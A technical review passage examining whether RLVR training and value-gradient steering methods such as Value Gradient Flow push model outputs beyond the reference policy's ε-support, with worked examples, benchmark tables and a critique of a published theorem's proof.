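Tilting can raise the entropy of the responses, although the same version says that tilting always lowers it. The proof sets the new entropy equal to the old entropy minus the KL divergence, but this equation does not hold in general. If the reference gives one wrong answer 90 per cent of the time and ten correct answers 1 per cent of the time each, filtering out the wrong answer leaves the correct ones at 10 per cent each, and the entropy rises from 0.56 to 2.30 nats.

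### Questions gained and lost

We can use the experiments of Wu and colleagues to test whether real training behaves like tilting. They compared models trained with RLVR with their base models. They mainly studied ProRL, a long training run that started from a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. ProRL used GRPO, an algorithm that samples several responses to a question and makes those with above-average rewards more probable. ProRL also used a KL penalty but periodically reset the reference to the current model. Each reset allows another tilt from the current policy, so after m stages the odds can increase by a factor of up to exp(m/β) instead of exp(1/β).

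The test questions covered mathematics, science, factual recall, code and puzzles from the Reasoning Gym collection. Each model had 4,096 or 8,192 attempts at each mathematics question, between 1,024 and 16,384 at each puzzle, and 1,024 or 2,048 at each of the other questions. A question counted as solved if any attempt succeeded.

| Trained model | Both solve | Only the trained model solves | Only the base model solves | Neither solves |
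|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4 reasoning plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

In every row, the losses outnumber the gains, but the losses are small compared with the number of questions both models solve. The second version of ProRL lost about 7 per cent of the questions its base model could solve, and its gains reduced the net loss to 5 per cent.

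Meanwhile, the trained models became much better on a single attempt. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, average accuracy rose from 31 per cent for the base model to 46 per cent for ProRL. With 8,192 attempts, the base model did better, solving 93 per cent of the problems against ProRL's 83 per cent. That gap is only three problems, so it is weak evidence by itself, and the totals in the table are better evidence.

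The effect varies widely between puzzles. In graph colouring, each point in a network must be given a colour so that no two connected points match. On the ordinary version, both models approached a perfect score given enough attempts, but ProRL needed fewer. On a version with 20 points, the base model did poorly even with many attempts, while ProRL reached a near-perfect score. In leg counting, where the task is to total the legs in a list of animals, ProRL's success levelled off early, and the base model went on to solve questions that ProRL never did.

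Some of the base model's extra successes may be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. If even one response in ten ended in a random number from that range, 8,192 attempts would include the right answer 56 per cent of the time. Leg counts are also easy to guess. A valid colouring of 20 points is much harder to hit by accident, since three colours allow 3.5 billion possibilities, so the gain on that puzzle looks more meaningful than a loss on leg counting. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that pass@k measures whether a model can retrieve a solution more than whether it can reason in a new way.

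The losses do not fit pure reweighting. Under tilting, the trained model's success rate on each question would be at least as high as the base model's. Chance could still produce losses, where the base model succeeds and the trained one fails, but with equal numbers of attempts, gains would be at least as common on average. ProRL had 175 losses and 48 gains. Decoding settings complicate the comparison a little because they alter both distributions after training.

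Another measurement supports the same conclusion. Perplexity is the inverse of a model's geometric mean probability per token, so a lower perplexity means that the model gives the text a higher probability per token. Wu and colleagues measured the perplexity of the base model's reasoning on questions that only the base model solved. On AIME 2024 problems, it was 1.36 under the base model and 1.60 under ProRL, so the geometric mean probability fell from 0.74 to 0.63. If this reasoning reached the right answer, tilting should have made it more likely.

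For the few OlympiadBench problems that only ProRL solved, ProRL's reasoning had a perplexity of 1.52 under the base model and 1.32 under ProRL. Wu and colleagues call the gap modest and conclude that training amplified solutions from the base model's low-probability tail. The gap is modest per token, but ProRL's responses on that benchmark average 6,678 tokens, and over that length it compounds to a factor of about 10⁴⁰⁹. Filtering for correct responses multiplies the probability of each one by 1/s, where s is the base model's success rate, so it could produce such a change only if s were about 10⁻⁴⁰⁹. Training evidently changed how the model writes as well as which answers it selects. The sample is only three problems, but a factor this large leaves a lot of room for error.

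Wu and colleagues also measured entropy. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, ProRL's entropy per token rose from 0.44 to 0.52, while the entropy of its final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66. In a 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO, another RLVR recipe, entropy per token rose from 0.18 to 0.29 and answer entropy fell from 1.61 to 0.61. The trained models thus vary their wording more but give less varied answers. The fall in answer entropy is limited evidence that training narrowed the models' reach, because any model that becomes more accurate on questions with one right answer will give fewer different answers.

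### Why gradient training is not pure reweighting

Tilting changes each response's probability according to its reward alone, so two correct responses to the same question keep the original ratio of their probabilities. Gradient training doesn't guarantee this, even in the simplest case.

Suppose that a policy has just three responses to a question and a separate adjustable score for each, which a softmax turns into probabilities. One correct response has a probability of 10 per cent, another correct one has 1 per cent, and a wrong one has 89 per cent. There is no KL penalty. Gradient ascent on the expected reward changes the score of response i at a rate of

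π(i) · (R(i) − average reward).

The factor π(i) appears because the policy learns from what it samples. The common correct response therefore initially gains score ten times as fast as the rare one, and the disparity grows. Solving the equations for very small steps gives the following probabilities when the policy is right 99 per cent of the time.

| Response | Before training | Tilting | Gradient ascent |
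|---|---|---|---|
| Common, correct | 10% | 90% | 98.6% |
| Rare, correct | 1% | 9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong | 89% | 1% | 1% |

Under gradient ascent, the probability of the rare correct response first rises to 1.8 per cent, then falls to less than half its original value. For ε = 0.5 per cent, the response is then outside the policy's ε-support, even though the reward never penalized it. With a KL penalty, the best policy is again the tilted policy, and long enough training would approach it. But many RLVR recipes omit the penalty, and ProRL repeatedly changed its reference policy.

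Real training adds random error. If a batch happens to contain the common correct response but not the rare one, the update raises the probability of the common one and lowers that of the rare one, which is then even less likely to appear in the next batch.

A neural network also can't adjust its score for one response without affecting others, because all its outputs depend on the same weights. Suppose a model writes two letters, choosing A or B for each independently and with equal probability. AB and BA are correct, and AA and BB are wrong. Tilting without a penalty would produce AB and BA half the time each. This model cannot represent that policy, because if its independent choices sometimes produce AB and sometimes BA, they must sometimes produce AA and BB too. It can be right every time only by always writing the same correct response, and any slight initial imbalance will decide which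 one. A language model avoids this restriction because it takes earlier tokens into account. But it still uses the same weights for every question, so an update that helps on one may hurt on another.

Because a model uses the same weights for every prompt, training can also move its policy further than reweighting could. Evaluation questions are normally absent from the training data, so responses to them were never rewarded and the tilting formula does not apply to them. If training on algebra problems teaches a model to check its work, its success rate on an unseen geometry problem may rise, and the bounds derived above for tilting and best-of-N do not limit the increase. The same training can also lower its success rate on leg counting.

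### Does reinforcement learning reach new solutions?

The debate began in 2025 with two seemingly opposed findings, which *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) summarises. Yue and colleagues argued that RLVR often improves a model's success with a few attempts without extending what it can solve with many. Liu and colleagues, who developed ProRL, argued that prolonged training lets a model solve some problems that extensive sampling from the base model had not solved. There is evidence for both positions, since ProRL gained 48 questions, as Liu and colleagues' argument suggests, but lost 175, which supports Yue and colleagues. Mingjie Liu, first author on the ProRL paper, also co-wrote the later versions of *The Invisible Leash*.

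Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as new. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes a test based on pass@k. If single-attempt success rises while success with many attempts stays at or below the base model's level, training has only reallocated probability within the existing support. If the model can solve previously unsolved problems with the same number of attempts, training has extended its capacity.

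By this test, however, pure reweighting can also move the boundary. Suppose the base model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts. It will probably fail all of 8,192 attempts, since its chance of at least one success is only 8 per cent. A tilt that multiplies the odds by 1,000 raises the success rate to about 1 per cent, and 8,192 attempts will then almost certainly include a correct one. The problem goes from unsolved to solved, even though the base model could have written every response. Near-perfect scores on the 20-point graph colouring puzzle could have arisen this way. A loss of coverage is more informative than a gain, because it shows that something other than tilting has happened.

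The number of attempts matters for the same reason. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the base model failed to solve in 256 attempts. A non-trivial fraction became solvable during ordinary RLVR, on mathematics problems like those in training and on a separate benchmark. As training continued, the model lost the ability to solve more and more problems, which offset these gains. By the sampling bound in the previous section, 256 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 1.2 per cent, so they do not establish the paper's claim that the base model could not reach the newly solved problems at all.

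A second experiment in the same paper sorted the training problems by how often the model initially solved them and trained on one group at a time. Training only on the group with the lowest success raised pass@256 above the base model's level on both benchmarks, whereas training on groups with higher success could produce progressively larger declines. So the losses seem to come, at least in part, from continuing to train on problems that the model already solves. Similarly, in the three-response example, the rare correct response gains probability early and loses it only after the policy is right most of the time. If this explanation is correct, the losses in Wu and colleagues' table result from the choice of training problems and are not inevitable with RLVR.

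On hard problems, GRPO often gets no training signal. It compares responses within a group, so if every response fails, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that group. With eight responses per group, about 8 per cent of groups contain a success when the success rate is 1 per cent, but fewer than one in 1,000 do when it is one in 10,000. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* identifies this as the main obstacle, since the problems that most need new reasoning provide no signal. In practice, the limit on RLVR comes from sampling. The tilting formula would raise a success rate of one in a billion as readily as one in ten, but a training run cannot apply it to a successful response it never samples.

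Synthetic tasks allow tighter control over what a model has already seen. *Select and Improve* (2026) studied chains of small algebra problems in which each result feeds into the next. The model was trained first on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems. Reinforcement learning extended the skill to longer chains when the worked examples included chains of two, but brought no improvement when they contained only single problems, even though the model could solve each problem separately. A lack of successful samples could explain the failure, since a model that has never linked two problems may almost never complete a chain of three. The result is in tension with an earlier experiment by Yuan and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning taught a model to combine skills it already had.

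*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) gives better evidence for transfer. Its models saw only three-operation chains in supervised training and were tested on unseen chains of four. Accuracy was 4.8 per cent after supervised training alone, 14.8 per cent after 300 further steps of reinforcement learning on single operations, and 42.6 per cent after 300 steps on three-operation chains. None of the reinforcement learning rewarded a four-operation chain, so reweighting the responses to the training questions cannot by itself explain the gain. However, the model could already solve some four-operation chains after supervised training, so the experiment does not show that reinforcement learning can produce a skill with no precedent in the base model.

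*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) looks for new abilities in the network's internal features instead of in its answers. These features are patterns of activity that researchers can associate with a kind of behaviour, and the paper scores each one for its connection to reasoning. Thirteen features had scores indistinguishable from zero early in RLVR and clearly positive ones by the end. The paper takes this as direct evidence that training builds new reasoning behaviour and does more than reweight existing circuits. That may be true of the circuits, but it doesn't settle whether the trained model's outputs fall outside the base model's ε-support. A network that had learned to imitate a perfectly filtered version of its base model would also need different weights and internal activity, and some features that were almost inactive before could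 become active. Distinguishing new outputs from filtered ones would require checking whether the responses that use the new features already appeared at some measurable rate among the base model's samples.

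## How does value-gradient steering produce an implicit policy, and how well does it perform?

The bounds on tilting and best-of-N do not apply to value-gradient steering, which moves the reference's outputs instead of choosing among them.

Many recent robot policies are diffusion or flow models, which start from random noise and refine it into an action over several steps. Training such a model towards higher estimated value normally requires passing the value's gradient back through every step, which tends to be unstable. Value Gradient Flow (Xu et al., ICLR 2026) leaves the generative model unchanged and moves its finished samples instead. In *VINE*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) attribute the instability to how the model samples its noise, and they train through all ten steps using a different sampler.

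### The algorithm

In a given state, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Draw N samples from a model of the reference. In offline learning, this is a generative model trained to imitate the recorded actions.
2. At each sample, compute the gradient of the estimated value, which points in the direction of steepest increase.
3. For each sample, average all N gradients, giving more weight to those of nearby samples.
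4. Move each sample along its averaged gradient, scaled by the step size η.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the samples have moved L times.
6. Return the sample with the highest estimated value.

Xu and colleagues use five samples in most experiments, because more would add computation and hardly improve performance.

They derive the moves from an objective that adds α times the policy's entropy to its expected value. The distribution that maximises this objective is

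π*(a) = exp(R(a)/α) / Z.

Unlike the tilted policy in the previous section, this target does not multiply the exponential by μ(a), so the reference affects it only through the data used to learn R. If the samples moved until they matched the target, their starting points would not matter. The procedure stops before then, so the samples still depend on the reference they started from.

To approach the target, the derivation repeatedly looks for a distribution q that minimises

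KL(q‖π*) + W²(q, current distribution) / 2h,

where h sets the size of the step. W is a transport distance, the root-mean-square distance that probability has to travel in the cheapest rearrangement of one distribution into the other. Unlike a KL divergence, such a distance remains informative when two distributions do not overlap, as Zhu and colleagues explain. The W² term discourages large moves from the current distribution but takes no account of how far that distribution has already travelled from the reference.

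Solving this exactly is infeasible, so the method tracks N samples a₁, …, a_N and moves each sample x to x + η · φ(x), where

φ(x) = (1/N) Σⱼ [k(aⱼ, x) · ∇R(aⱼ)/α + ∇k(aⱼ, x)].

The kernel k(a, x) = exp(−|a − x|²/2σ²) equals 1 when the two samples coincide and falls towards zero as they separate. The first term is the averaged value gradient. The second term, whose gradient is taken with respect to aⱼ, pushes samples apart so that they don't all gather at one peak.

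Dropping the entropy bonus removes the repulsion and leaves

φ(x) = (1/N) Σⱼ k(aⱼ, x) · ∇R(aⱼ),

with α absorbed into the step size. Xu and colleagues state that their experiments use this simpler version. However, their toy experiment sets α to 0.1, although the simpler version has no α, and their sample code includes the repulsion term. The toy experiment may therefore have used the full update.

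### Two samples on a line

Take the robot arm whose records contain movements of 4 and 5 centimetres, and suppose that the learned value is R(x) = 6x − x²/2. It peaks at 6, and its gradient is 6 − x, which is 2 at the first sample and 1 at the second. With σ = 1, the kernel between the samples is exp(−1/2), or 0.607. Without repulsion,

φ(4) = ½ (2 + 0.607 × 1) = 1.30 and φ(5) = ½ (1 + 0.607 × 2) = 1.11.

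With η = 0.5, the samples move to 4.65 and 5.55. The procedure returns 5.55, which has an estimated value of 17.9, compared with 17.5 for a movement of 5.

Repulsion adds −0.607 inside the first bracket and +0.607 inside the second. With α = 1, φ(4) falls to 1.00 and φ(5) rises to 1.41, so the gap between the samples widens instead of narrowing.

| | First sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 5 |
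| One step, no repulsion | 4.65 | 5.55 |
| One step, repulsion | 4.50 | 5.70 |
| Three steps, no repulsion | 5.32 | 6.08 |
| Limit, no repulsion | 6 | 6 |
| Limit, repulsion | 5.26 | 6.74 |

After three steps without repulsion, the second sample has overshot the peak because the first sample's gradient still pushes it forward. In the limit, both samples reach the peak. On a value function with several peaks, each sample's starting point would largely determine which peak it reached.

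The target for α = 1 is N(6, 1), which puts 84 per cent of its probability above 5, the longest recorded movement. If the two recorded movements, 4 and 5, are equally common, tilting with β = 1 gives them probabilities of 18 and 82 per cent.

### The transport budget

Xu and colleagues call the amount of movement the transport budget and treat it as a replacement for an explicit penalty. It depends mainly on the number of steps L and the step size η. Without repulsion, a plain gradient step moves a sample by at most η times the steepest slope of the value function, since no kernel weight exceeds 1. (The paper also bounds a statistical distance between the original and moved samples.)

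The same L and η can therefore give very different distances in different tasks. If a designer multiplies all rewards by ten, the gradients and the moves grow tenfold, although the best action stays the same. The sample code passes the moves through an optimiser, and some optimisers rescale gradients, which would change the distances again.

Training and testing have separate budgets. During training, the procedure draws samples in the next state s′, moves them L_train times and sets the target for the recorded action to

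r + γ · (average of Q(s′, a′) over the moved samples).

If L_train were zero, Q would approach the value of the behaviour policy. Moving the samples makes Q estimate the value of a better policy, but it also adds estimates for unrecorded actions to the targets, which starts bootstrapping error. Averaging five estimates instead of taking the highest reduces this risk but does not remove it.

To save time, Xu and colleagues train another network on recorded actions only to predict the value gradient. Once a sample moves away from the recorded actions, its next direction depends on how well this network extrapolates.

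A developer can change the number of test steps, L_test, without retraining. When L_test is zero, the samples don't move, and the procedure returns the best of five draws from the model of the data. This is ordinary best-of-N with N = 5, so the best-of-N bound applies again. However, the value function was still trained on moved samples, which can change which draw is chosen.

The listed settings for L_test are 0, 1, 2 and 3. Several tasks used five steps in training, so for those tasks every listed setting means fewer steps at test time than in training. The settings tables give L_train and η for each task but not the L_test used for each score, so some of the reported scores could come from zero test steps.

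### Moving a sentence

Words are discrete, so the reward has no gradient with respect to them. For language models, Xu and colleagues therefore apply the gradient updates to a continuous representation of the whole response. This can be a matrix with one embedding (a list of numbers) for each token, or the latent vector from which a diffusion or flow language model generates text. The gradient of the reward passes back through the decoder to this representation, the update changes the representation, and the decoder turns the result into tokens.

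Decoding makes the size of a change hard to control. Suppose two tokens have embeddings at 0 and 1 on a line, and the decoder picks the nearer one. Moving the first token's embedding by 0.4 changes nothing, but moving it by 0.6 replaces the token. The update also doesn't use the base model to check whether the new token fits the words around it, so a small move in the representation could produce a sentence to which the base model gives an extremely low probability. The paper does not specify the decoder or the number of steps when describing its language experiments.

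### Results on control tasks

The toy experiment has two-dimensional actions and a true reward with two peaks. All three methods learn from the same data, which come only from regions of mediocre reward. Best-of-20 improves on the recorded actions but stays within the region they cover. Flow Q-learning (FQL) trains a one-step policy on the value gradient with a penalty for leaving the data, but errors in the learned reward lead it to poor actions. Value Gradient Flow, with three samples and five steps, reaches the region of high true reward.

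In this example, the samples move beyond the data to actions that are good under the known true reward. But this is one constructed problem, and the gradient of the learned reward happened to point toward those actions from where the samples started.

D4RL scores run from 0 for random behaviour to 100 for an expert. Xu and colleagues tested Value Gradient Flow on 15 datasets with five random seeds each. It had the highest average score on ten of them, including five of the six AntMaze datasets, in which a four-legged robot must cross a maze.

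Value-gradient steering did not get the top score on any of the three datasets that mix mediocre with expert behaviour. For a one-legged hopping robot, it scored 97.9 with mediocre data and 98.3 with the mixture, so the expert data hardly helped. With the same change in data, IVR, an earlier method that reweights recorded actions, improved from 75.5 to 111.8. If the data already contain excellent actions, selecting them can work better than moving away from them.

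OGBench is a newer and harder collection of tasks. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over five tasks per environment, again with five seeds. ReBRAC trains a Gaussian policy with a penalty for deviating from the data. IDQL applies best-of-N to a diffusion model of the data and trains its value function only on recorded actions.

| Environment | Value Gradient Flow | FQL | ReBRAC | IDQL | L_train × η |
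|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| antmaze-giant | 3 | 9 | 26 | 0 | 5 × 0.1 |
| humanoidmaze-medium | 72 | 58 | 22 | 1 | 1 × 0.05 |
| humanoidmaze-large | 15 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 × 0.05 |
| antsoccer-arena | 63 | 60 | 0 | 12 | 2 × 0.05 |
| cube-single | 96 | 96 | 91 | 95 | 1 × 0.05 |
| cube-double | 70 | 29 | 12 | 15 | 1 × 0.05 |
| scene | 60 | 56 | 41 | 46 | 1 × 0.1 |
| puzzle-3x3 | 75 | 30 | 21 | 10 | 5 × 0.1 |
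| puzzle-4x4 | 45 | 17 | 14 | 29 | 5 × 0.1 |

The largest gains are on cube-double, where a robot arm rearranges two cubes, and puzzle-3x3, where it presses buttons that also switch their neighbours. Xu and colleagues tuned the training budget for each environment. If they also chose L_test by its score, the results are probably biased upward. That bias could explain the three-point lead on antsoccer-arena, but it is unlikely to explain the 41-point lead on cube-double, where the standard deviation between seeds is 8.

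The method fails completely on some tasks, which the averages do not show. On humanoidmaze-medium, it succeeds at least 86 per cent of the time on four tasks and never on the fifth. On antmaze-giant, it succeeds 9 and 6 per cent of the time on two tasks and never on the other three. ReBRAC does better on antmaze-giant, although its results vary a lot from seed to seed. Both puzzles used the same training budget as antmaze-giant, so the budget is not too large or too small in general.

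In another experiment, each agent trained for a million steps offline and then a million more while acting in the environment. Value Gradient Flow outperformed FQL at both the start and the end of the second phase, and it improved faster.

### Results on language models

The language experiments start from Pythia-2.8B, a small model by current standards. After supervised training, it wrote summaries of online posts (TL;DR) and replies in conversations (Anthropic-HH). GPT-4 then compared each output with another text. According to the table headings, this was the dataset's reference summary or preferred reply, but the main text implies that it was the output of the model before alignment.

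| Method | Win rate, summaries | Win rate, conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 48.5% | 46.2% |
| PPO | 57.3% | 45.5% |
| DPO | 61.2% | 51.5% |
| Best-of-N | 58.3% | 49.0% |
| Value Gradient Flow | 68.1% | 59.0% |

PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and DPO trains the model directly on people's preferences. Value Gradient Flow beats best-of-N by about ten points on both tasks. The judge is separate from the reward model, so the improvement is not limited to the score that the method optimizes.

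The size of the advantage is harder to interpret. The paper does not give N for best-of-N, and a larger N might close part of the gap. It also reports no margin of error for the win rates. With 300 comparisons per method, a difference of 9.8 points would be about two and a half standard errors. The paper does not report the length of the outputs or their probability under the supervised model, either of which would help show what the steering changed.

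### Does the improvement come from leaving the support?

Xu and colleagues never measure how often the steered outputs fall outside the reference's ε-support, and their support theorem does not give this frequency. Their results therefore do not show that leaving the ε-support caused the gains.

Steering can also improve an action while keeping it within the data, as when the robot arm's action moves from 4 to 4.5. Apart from puzzle-3x3, the largest gain over FQL was on cube-double, which used a single training step of 0.05, the smallest training budget in the table. This is consistent with a small adjustment, but we can't tell how far the actions moved without knowing the size of the gradients.

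How the value function is trained may also matter. IDQL never moves its samples, but it also trains its value function differently, so its low scores can't be attributed to the lack of movement alone. A cleaner comparison keeps the trained value function fixed and changes only the number of test steps.

Xu and colleagues found in this ablation that the best number of steps depends on the dataset. More steps generally help when the data are poor and the value function remains accurate beyond them. When the value function extrapolates badly, extra steps follow its errors, so it is sensible to use zero steps, which can still beat the reference policy. A developer can't easily tell from the data which case applies, because the errors concern actions missing from the data.

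The ablation is the paper's best evidence that moving samples matters, but it does not separate moves within the ε-support from moves out of it. One could separate them by computing the density of each final action under the flow model of the data, fixing a threshold, and comparing the success of policies restricted to actions above the threshold with that of policies restricted to actions below it.

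### Later comparisons

*Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a related method, GradStep, as a baseline and cites Value Gradient Flow as a source for it. GradStep takes a few gradient steps from finished actions. On 20 OGBench tasks with ten seeds each, it did clearly worse than the paper's own method, QGF, which adds value gradients while the action is still being generated.

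This comparison does not replicate Value Gradient Flow, because every method in it used the same value function, trained only on recorded actions, whereas Value Gradient Flow trains its own on moved samples. The datasets were also much larger, with 100 million recorded steps, and each policy planned five actions at a time. The result still suggests that moving finished samples makes weak use of the gradient when the value function has not been trained for it.

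In the same experiments, best-of-N fell short of QGF with four draws. With 16, it performed slightly better than QGF but used far more compute. Selection can therefore match gradient steering in some settings if it has enough samples.

The paper also measured how far actions were from the nearest recorded ones. One baseline, which evaluated the value gradient at unfinished, noisy actions, reached higher estimated values than best-of-N but performed poorly. Its actions were the furthest from the data among the gradient methods compared. Stronger guidance improved QGF's performance on most environments up to a point, but going further could reduce it. The paper attributes this decline to actions leaving the support of the dataset.

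Yang and colleagues cite Value Gradient Flow but do not test it. Their OGBench results show how much scores depend on the experimental protocol. ReBRAC scores 57 per cent on antmaze-giant in their results but 26 per cent in those of Xu and colleagues, and FQL scores 46 per cent on cube-double, compared with 29 per cent. The method Yang and colleagues propose scores 76 per cent on antmaze-giant but only 4 per cent on cube-double. DSRL has their best cube-double score, 74 per cent. It keeps a generative model of the data fixed and learns which starting noise to give it. DSRL can return only actions that the fixed model can generate, so a high score on cube-double does not require transport beyond the model's exact support.

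## When does a steered policy leave the reference's ε-support?

A steered policy leaves the reference's ε-support when steering moves samples from a dense enough region to one where the reference has low density, without spreading them out too much. The change-of-variables formula gives the exact condition.

### The density after a move

Suppose that steering moves each sample a to T(a) = a + ηφ(a), where φ gives the direction and η is the step size. Assume that T is smooth and has a smooth inverse, so no two samples land in the same place. In one dimension, T stretches a short interval around a by a factor of |T′(a)|. The interval holds the same probability before and after the move, so its density falls by that factor. In several dimensions, the factor is |det DT(a)|, where DT(a) is the matrix of T's partial derivatives and the determinant measures the change in volume. The steered policy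 π therefore has the density

π(T(a)) = μ(a) / |det DT(a)|.

It leaves the reference's ε-support exactly when some a satisfies both

μ(a) ≥ ε · |det DT(a)| and μ(T(a)) < ε.

T(a) is in the policy's ε-support by the left inequality and outside the reference's by the right one. If T doubles volumes around a, for example, the left inequality requires the reference's density at a to be at least 2ε.

The update in Value Gradient Flow comes from *Stein Variational Gradient Descent* (Liu and Wang, 2016), an algorithm for drawing samples from a target distribution. Liu and Wang noted that its moves are one-to-one if the steps are small enough. In *S2AC*, Messaoud, Mokeddem and colleagues (2024) use the same moves for a reinforcement learning policy. They prove that a move has an inverse when the step size is much smaller than the kernel width σ, which sets how far samples influence each other. With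 σ = 0.1, the kernel was too narrow for this to hold, and the density formula gave the wrong entropy even after the samples had settled.

If T sends several points to the same position, their contributions to the density add up. Two contributions of 0.03 make 0.06, so with ε = 0.05 a policy can leave the reference's ε-support even if neither starting point meets the condition alone.

Over L steps, the stretching factors multiply. In logarithms,

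log π(a_L) = log μ(a₀) − Σₗ log |det DTₗ(aₗ)|.

For small steps, each logarithm is close to η times the sum of the partial derivatives ∂φᵢ/∂aᵢ. This sum, written ∇·φ, measures how strongly φ spreads nearby samples. Messaoud and colleagues use this approximation because it avoids computing determinants. It is accurate for a step of 0.05 but rough for one of 0.5. If φ(a) = −a and η = 0.5, the true logarithm is −0.69 and the approximation is −0.5, which makes the estimated density 18 per cent too low.

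With several samples, each sample's direction depends on where the others are, so the map T changes from one draw to the next and the policy's density is an average over these maps. T is fixed for a single sample, and Liu and Wang expect it to approach a fixed map again as the number of samples grows.

### A shift and a contraction

If the reference is N(0, 1) and ε is 0.05, the ε-support is [−2.04, 2.04]. With one sample, the kernel weight is 1 and there is no repulsion, so φ(a) is the slope of the value function.

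If R(a) = a, which has a slope of 1 everywhere, and η = 0.5, every sample moves to a + 0.5. This shift doesn't stretch the distribution, so the determinant is 1 and the policy is N(0.5, 1). Its ε-support is [−1.54, 2.54], which extends beyond the reference's. A sample at 2 starts where the reference's density is 0.054 and lands at 2.5, where that density is 0.018. But the probability outside the reference's ε-support rises only from 4.2 to 6.8 per cent.

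When R(a) = −a²/2, R peaks at the centre of the data and has slope −a, so with η = 0.5 every sample moves from a to a/2. The determinant is ½, so the density at the new position is twice what it was at the old one. A starting point therefore needs a density of only 0.025, which extends the range of qualifying points to [−2.35, 2.35]. Halving these positions gives the steered policy an ε-support of [−1.18, 1.18], well within the reference's.

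### A theorem without conditions

Xu and colleagues claim that leaving always happens. Their Theorem 2 states that if π is the policy that Value Gradient Flow produces with N samples and L steps, then

supp_ε(π) ⊈ supp_ε(μ).

The theorem places no conditions on ε, the value function, the step size or the number of steps. The contraction to a/2 is a counterexample at every positive threshold up to about 0.31, including ε = 0.05. The contracted policy does leave the reference's ε-support at some higher thresholds because, by the comparison lemma, any policy that differs from its reference must leave at some threshold.

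The counterexample also works with five samples, the number Xu and colleagues usually use, if the kernel is so narrow that the samples don't affect each other. Each sample then moves along a fifth of its own gradient, to 0.9a, and the procedure returns the sample with the highest value, which is the one nearest to zero. This policy also stays inside the reference's ε-support at ε = 0.05.

A flat value function gives a simpler counterexample. Without repulsion, no sample moves, so the policy equals the reference and does not leave its ε-support for any ε.

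The theorem also fails when repulsion is added. With R(a) = −a²/2 and an entropy weight α of 1, the target distribution exp(R/α)/Z is N(0, 1), the same as the reference. Liu and Wang show that in the limit of many samples, φ is zero everywhere if and only if the samples follow the target. The pull towards the peak and the repulsion therefore cancel, and the policy again equals the reference.

### Where the proof fails

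The proof covers discrete and continuous policies separately, and only for one step. In the discrete case, the reference has outcomes a₁, …, a_N. To stay within the reference's support, the steered policy's outcome would have to land exactly on one of these points. According to the proof, a slight disturbance to the value gradient would make it miss, so an exact hit "almost surely" doesn't happen.

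This argument never uses ε. If the list consists of samples from a continuous reference, a point can be off the list and still be in the ε-support. For example, the contraction moves samples at 1 and 2 to 0.5 and 1. By the proof's criterion, the policy has left because 0.5 isn't on the list, even though the reference is denser at 0.5 than at 1. If the outcomes are discrete, such as a language model's tokens, the decoder may return the original token after a small move. The argument also treats the gradient as random, but the theorem is about any given value function. A lone sample at the peak of its value function has zero gradient, so it doesn't move.

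For continuous policies, the proof assumes that the reference and the policy after one step are both Gaussian, say N(m₀, s₀²) and N(m₁, s₁²). This is true for some kernels. *Uniform-in-time Propagation-of-Chaos for Stein Variational Gradient Descent* (2026) derives the motion for the kernel 1 + aᵀx and a standard Gaussian target. Each sample x moves with velocity

−m + (I − S)x,

where m is the mean of the current samples, S is the average of xxᵀ and I is the identity matrix. The velocity is a constant plus a linear function of x, and such a map turns one Gaussian into another. *Towards understanding Accelerated Stein Variational Gradient Flow* (2025) finds the same form for a wider class of these kernels.

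Value Gradient Flow's kernel, by contrast, fades with distance. For N(0, 1), R(a) = −a²/2, σ = 1 and many samples, the update without repulsion is

φ(x) = −0.354 · x · exp(−x²/4).

This pulls a sample at 1 inward by 0.28η but a sample at 4 by only 0.03η, so the resulting distribution is not Gaussian. The Gaussian assumption also fits badly with the method's purpose, because a Gaussian has only one peak and Xu and colleagues present their policy's ability to preserve several peaks as an advantage.

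The proof then sets ∇R equal to the gradient of log π, where π is the policy after one step. In the derivation of the algorithm, ∇R/α is the gradient of the target's log density, and the samples approach the target only over many steps. In the contraction example, ∇R at a = 1 is −1, but the gradient of log π there is −4.

The gradient of the kernel appears to have the wrong sign. For a sample at a and a neighbour at aⱼ, the correct derivative with respect to aⱼ is

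∇k(aⱼ, a) = k(aⱼ, a) · (a − aⱼ)/σ².

The factor a − aⱼ pushes the sample away from its neighbour, as in Liu and Wang's formula and in Xu and colleagues' main text and sample code. The proof by Xu and colleagues has aⱼ − a instead, which pulls the sample towards its neighbour. The proof also divides by the reference's variance s₀², although the kernel has its own width σ.

The proof simplifies the result by dropping the average of k(aⱼ, a)(m₀ − aⱼ) over the reference, on the grounds that the Gaussian is symmetric. The average is zero only if a is at the mean. Elsewhere the kernel gives more weight to samples on a's side of the mean, so they no longer balance those on the other side. For N(0, 1) with σ = 1, the average at a = −2.04 is 0.26.

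The proof's last step would fail even if the earlier steps were correct. Those steps assume that m₁ is at least as large as m₀ in the first coordinate, and are meant to show that the leftmost point of the reference's ε-support moves right. The rest of the set lies to the right of that point, so this movement takes the point inward, but the last step concludes that the point has left the set. In the example, a point starting at −2.04 would have to move more than 4.08 to the right to leave the set.

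A point that moves out of the reference's ε-support shows that the policy has left it only if the policy's density at the new location is at least ε. Under T(a) = 2a with ε = 0.05, the boundary point 2.04 moves to 4.08, where the policy's density is 0.025, so 4.08 is outside both ε-supports. The policy does leave the reference's ε-support, but through points that start closer to the centre. For example, a sample at 1.2 moves to 2.4, which is outside the reference's ε-support and where the policy's density is 0.097.

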